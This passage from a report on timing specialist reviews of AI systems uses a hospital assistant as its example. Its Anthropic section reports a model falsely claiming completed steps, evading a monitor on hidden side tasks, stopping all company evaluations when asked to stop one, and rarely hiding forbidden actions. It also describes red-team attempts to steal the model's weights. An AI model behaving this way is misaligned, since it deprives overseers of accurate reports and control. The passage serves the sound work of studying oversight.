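| Both | 8.8 | 52 | 1.2 |

A group that can do only one review should choose the late one, since it leaves fewer flaws. Adding an early review saves 28 days of repairs and catches a little more. If the early reviewer notices only obvious flaws that the late reviewer would have found anyway, the early review would not make the system safer, but it would still save 36 days.

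Many ideas never become projects, which weakens the case for early review. If the group builds one idea in four, an early review saves an average of seven days per idea. Such a review is therefore worth an hour or a day of a specialist's time, but not a month.

### Canada's compromise

The Government of Canada looks for a single point at which peer reviewers have enough to examine and the department can still act on their findings. It suggests one to three months for a review, though this can vary with the system's complexity and impact level, the number of reviewers and the security clearance they need. The review should follow any privacy assessment, with the impact and security assessments finished or under way. All of this has to happen before production, and a team that builds software in short cycles should aim to finish the review before its first production version.

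This order lets the peer reviewer check the privacy and security specialists' work instead of repeating it. But the suggested documents include source code, performance figures and permission to operate the system, most of which don't exist until the team has built much of the system. The peer reviewer therefore enters fairly late, and any early advice has to come from someone else.

Canada's order could also cause trouble at the hospital, where the privacy reviewer and the clinician may disagree about access to old medical notes. If the privacy reviewer finished first, the clinician's objection might come too late. The two should therefore meet at least once while the team is still designing the assistant.

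### Two gates for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires two senior reviews for certain autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military puts it into operational use.

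| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human control | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the controls, procedures and training allow this |
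| Testing | Plans for realistic tests | Assessments of how the weapon performs under realistic conditions |
| Security and failures | A design that limits failures and their effects | Working protections, and monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Legal review |

The officials ask for evidence that can exist at each gate, so they examine plans before development and results before fielding. Two of the three offices take part in both reviews, so they can compare the finished weapon with the plans they approved.

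A working group supports these officials, who are not specialists in every risk. Its members come from the Department of Defense's legal, AI and weapons-testing offices, among others, and from the Joint Staff. The department also requires tests to include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is close to an alignment reviewer's job, though the directive doesn't use the term.

The review before development comes after laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the policy does not cover this work, which belongs to the science and technology phase. Even the most advanced autonomous weapons programs were still in that phase in 2023. A military service can therefore become attached to a concept before the senior officials have to consider it.

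Some weapons are exempt, including certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks. The department wants officials to document the reason for an exemption before development and again before fielding, so a weapon wrongly exempted at the proposal stage gets a second check once its design is clear.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a significant loophole. It also cites a department spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Seven years into the original policy, there was therefore still no experience to show whether the two reviews worked.

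The version described here took effect on 25 January 2023. In July 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still called for updating those definitions, which suggests that the Pentagon had not replaced them by then.

### Rejecting ideas before anyone builds them

A review can start well before formal development if reviewers can judge an idea from a page of text. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tried this with 15 professionals who had at least two years' experience developing new uses of AI. The invitation to take part did not mention ethics. Six of the participants were user experience designers, and the others included data scientists, engineers and business strategists.

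The participants formed four teams, met online for 90 minutes and pretended to work for an education company. Each team considered six ideas that the researchers had prepared. A card for each idea described who would pay for the system, who would use it, whom it would affect, what it would do and what data it would need. Participants first rated the ideas alone, using 15 questions about value, feasibility, cost and possible harm. Then the team discussed the ratings and placed each idea on a grid of risks and benefits.

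All four teams rated two ideas high in risk and low in benefit. One was software that would grade teachers' performance, and the other would watch students' faces and movements for signs of cheating during exams. The teams decided that the possible harm to teachers outweighed the money the grading software might bring in. They also changed some ideas instead of rejecting them. One participant suggested that an essay-grading system could show teachers example essays for comparison and leave the scoring to them.

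The teams agreed with one another about the worst ideas after only a few minutes on each, which is encouraging. But those dangers may have been easy to recognize, because the researchers had drawn on a database of AI incidents for the high-risk ideas. Nobody judged the same ideas without the cards and questions, so the study can't show how much the method helped. As Jung and colleagues acknowledge, participants were judging other people's ideas, had just met and mostly knew little about educational technology. They also had no budget or promotion at stake.

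The teams also included no security, privacy or ethics specialists, so the study supports early review in general but not the early entry of any particular specialist. But the participants wanted to consider privacy law at this stage because it affects what a team can build and how much it costs. They also said that executives and investors often override such judgments in real companies, so an early session needs at least one person who can drop an idea.

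Comparing several ideas also encourages criticism. Earlier research that Jung and colleagues cite found that people rate a design more highly, and hesitate to criticize it, when they see only one. The hospital group could compare its assistant with an extra nurse for the portal, a form that asks patients about warning signs, and an assistant that ranks messages but can't book appointments. A clinician could make this comparison in an hour. A reviewer who arrives just before release can judge only the version that the group has paid for.

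Specialists can also improve an idea worth pursuing. Before Microsoft built safeguards into Copilot Health, its reviewers and product team identified the risk that users would leave out important details, such as a recent long flight. The team then designed the service to ask follow-up questions based on good clinical practice. Clinical experts helped design the automated tests, and more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries took part in evaluations before release. Microsoft doesn't report how many dangerous answers the follow-up questions prevented, but a team can add such questions much more easily before deciding how the conversation works.

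### Advisers who later judge their own advice

Specialists who join early may later overlook flaws in decisions they influenced, a drawback that the example with 10 flaws leaves out. For instance, a clinician who persuades the team in January to give the assistant a short list of past diagnoses may be slow to notice in June that the list omits something important. Canada addresses this risk by requiring peer reviewers to disclose any earlier work on a system.

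Bringing in every specialist only at the end would protect their independence, but the team would make its main design decisions without them. For the most serious risks, the organization should use two specialists. The hospital's own clinician can advise from the start, and the clinician from another hospital, who had no part in the design, can examine the evidence before release. The weapons directive provides a little of this separation by replacing one of the three approving offices between the gates.

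Most projects could not afford a second reviewer for every risk. If the privacy reviewer's early advice was to remove data that nobody needed, a second reviewer would have little to dispute. The hospital should pay for a second reviewer where a wrong judgment could kill someone.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Security, privacy and clinical reviewers can learn a good deal from a plan, but an alignment reviewer often needs a working model. Anthropic added a review of Claude Mythos Preview after training and before its staff could use the model widely, because the model was so capable that Anthropic worried about what it might do inside the company's computer systems. Previously, employees could use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready.

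For 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the model, and the company kept it out of internal tools in which it could act as an agent. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, ran about a dozen short investigations at the same time. They included:

- an automated search for bad behavior, and a second version that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested
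- tests of whether it could get around safeguards, or was hiding dangerous abilities
- a measure of how well it could reason without writing down its steps
- a replay of a week of real requests from employees who use AI to write code
- a review of its recent behavior during training
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own underlying data or important security keys

The team found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing aims of its own, and the model had refused to help with the thefts. However, it sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had not, and it was better than its predecessor at carrying out hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. The team combined these findings into a single recommendation to go ahead. Research leaders reviewed it, and Anthropic made the model available internally on 24 February 2026.

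The most concerning behavior appeared only later, while employees were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped every similar evaluation running at the company, despite warnings to be careful. In rare cases, early versions tried to hide actions they appeared to recognize as forbidden. Anthropic concluded that the models were taking reckless shortcuts to complete their tasks, not pursuing a hidden goal. It changed the training several times in response and believes the final version is much better.

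Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed these problems. Its automated tests didn't imitate very long work sessions well, and a small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of tasks that the whole company would give the model. Because the deadline was short, the team was also inclined to look for blatant failures. The company concluded that it should have practiced the tests on an earlier version of the model to find problems with the tests.

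A longer review would have helped with some of this, but probably not with the rarest behavior. Anthropic saw attempts at concealment in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At a rate of one in 100,000, and if interactions were independent, a test with 10,000 interactions would have had only about a 10 percent chance of including an attempt. The team would have needed about 300,000 interactions for a 95 percent chance. Employees who use a model every day can produce that many, but a dozen test teams working for a day might not.

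The drawback of monitored use is that the incidents are real. Anthropic could restart its evaluations, but a hospital can't undo a missed emergency, so its nurses should keep reading every message as they did before during internal use. If the assistant misses one urgent message in 1,000, the nurses would have to see about 3,000 urgent messages for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one miss. At 1,000 urgent messages a month, internal use would have to last about three months, much longer than an impatient manager might choose.

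Anthropic still considered the 24-hour review worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models. That seems right, because the review could catch a blatantly dangerous model before it reached the company's systems. The monitoring could catch problems too rare for a short test. Neither could replace the work during training, when Anthropic's staff had already seen loosely similar shortcuts but couldn't tell how they would carry over to real use.

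### Changes that call for a new review

Even three months of careful use is little evidence of how an agent will behave once the hospital gives it a new tool. An agent's risks depend on how models, tools, data and permissions work together, and an organization can change any of these after release. Microsoft considers one-off assessments less effective for such systems and describes a broader shift toward continuous governance. Its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) adds that, as well as assessing systems before deployment, organizations need to monitor them, test them and intervene when necessary.

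Under the weapons directive, an approved weapon needs a new senior review, before development and again before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Countermeasures matter because a system can become more dangerous even if nobody changes it. For example, a hospital's defenses against prompt injection may stop working because attackers have learned a new method.

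| What changes | Example at the hospital | Who should look again |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The assistant can now order repeat prescriptions | Security reviewer, clinician and alignment reviewer |
| Data | It starts reading letters from other hospitals | Privacy and security reviewers, and a clinician |
| Purpose | Managers start using its records to judge how fast nurses work | Privacy and alignment reviewers |
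| Patients | The children's clinic starts using it | A clinician who treats children, and the privacy reviewer |
| Model | The seller replaces the underlying model | Clinician, security reviewer and alignment reviewer, plus the privacy reviewer if the handling of data changes |
| Attackers' methods | Researchers publish a new way to plant instructions in messages | Security reviewer |

The purpose can change without any new software. If managers begin to reward nurses for closing messages quickly, the nurses' work and the assistant's records will both change. The project team may not consider this a change to the AI system, so the hospital's rule should mention it.

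To avoid repeating a full review after every update, the hospital group could keep one page for each project that lists the model, tools, data, purpose and patients the reviewers approved. Someone outside the team would compare each proposed change with that page and call back only the specialists whose areas it affects. If 60 projects each changed four times a year and each check took 15 minutes, checking them all would take 60 hours a year. The group would also need a way to catch changes that the team forgets to report, such as automatic alerts when the assistant's permissions change.

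Microsoft's records suggest how much security work remains after release. In 2025 its security response center received more than 11,000 reports, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified 28 percent of the cases as "not a vulnerability". Microsoft is a huge company with many products, so a hospital would see far fewer reports.

A security reviewer has to settle what a system will record while the team is still designing it, because investigators can search only the logs that the system keeps. The privacy reviewer, who may object to detailed logs, should join that discussion. For example, outside researchers found a way to use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in a central audit log. Microsoft had other logs that recorded the activity. It searched more than 90 million entries and found no evidence that the flaw had harmed customers.

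A gradual release makes these later reviews more useful. Microsoft offered Copilot Cowork through a limited program in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. It offered Copilot Health first to selected adults in the United States, the population it had consulted in its user research. In both cases, it planned to learn from a smaller group before more people depended on the product. The hospital could likewise start with one clinic, provided nurses there kept checking every message.

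### Stages and reviewers

The hospital group can spread a specialist's time over the project. A clinician with 10 hours might spend one hour on the idea, two on the design, four on testing, two on internal use and one on release. The privacy reviewer should spend a larger share of their time on the design, when the team decides what the assistant may read. An alignment reviewer is the hardest to hire and learns most from a working system, so the group can usually wait until the design stage to bring one in. Work during operation and after changes would need extra hours.

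The table gives the full schedule. "Rule" means a law, standard or official guide in some field already requires or recommends this kind of check at about this stage, though it may not bind the hospital. "Evidence" means a study or documented case supports the timing, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes do for tests under realistic conditions. "Judgment" means the entry rests on the arguments above because neither rules nor evidence settle the matter.

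Ten of the 32 entries are based on rules, eight on evidence and 14 on judgment. Most of the evidence consists of single cases or companies' accounts of their own work. The privacy reviewer's column contains no evidence, because privacy law sets much of the timing and researchers have hardly tested it. The alignment reviewer's column contains no rules, although the weapons directive comes close to one by requiring an analysis of unexpected behavior, and some frontier developers have their own rules.

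| Stage | Security reviewer | Privacy reviewer | Domain-safety reviewer | Alignment reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Joins only if the system could take actions (judgment) | Gives first advice (rule) | Compares the idea with alternatives (judgment) | Usually waits (judgment) |
| Design | Checks permissions, defenses and logs (rule) | Advises on the impact assessment (rule) | Starts the hazard log (rule) | Questions the target and the power to act (judgment) |
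| Data and training | Checks the seller's software before the contract (judgment) | Completes advice before real messages enter the system (rule) | Checks that the past messages include rare emergencies (judgment) | Examines training at the seller (evidence) |
| Testing | Attacks a copy of the system (evidence) | Checks what the tests store (judgment) | Judges rankings under realistic conditions (evidence) | Compares results with and without the target (evidence) |
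| Internal use | Tests the system before staff get access (evidence) | Checks who can read the logs (judgment) | Compares the rankings with the nurses' own (judgment) | Runs a short test first, then monitors (evidence) |
| Release | Confirms that the system is secure enough to operate (rule) | Compares the finished system with the assessment (judgment) | Reviews the safety case (rule) | Reports unresolved doubts (judgment) |
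| Operation | Investigates reported flaws (evidence) | Samples what the assistant reads (judgment) | Reviews missed emergencies (judgment) | Looks for rare or slowly growing problems (evidence) |
| Change | Rechecks permissions and defenses (rule) | Updates the assessment (rule) | Repeats the clinical tests that the change affects (rule) | Repeats the comparison if the model or target changes (judgment) |
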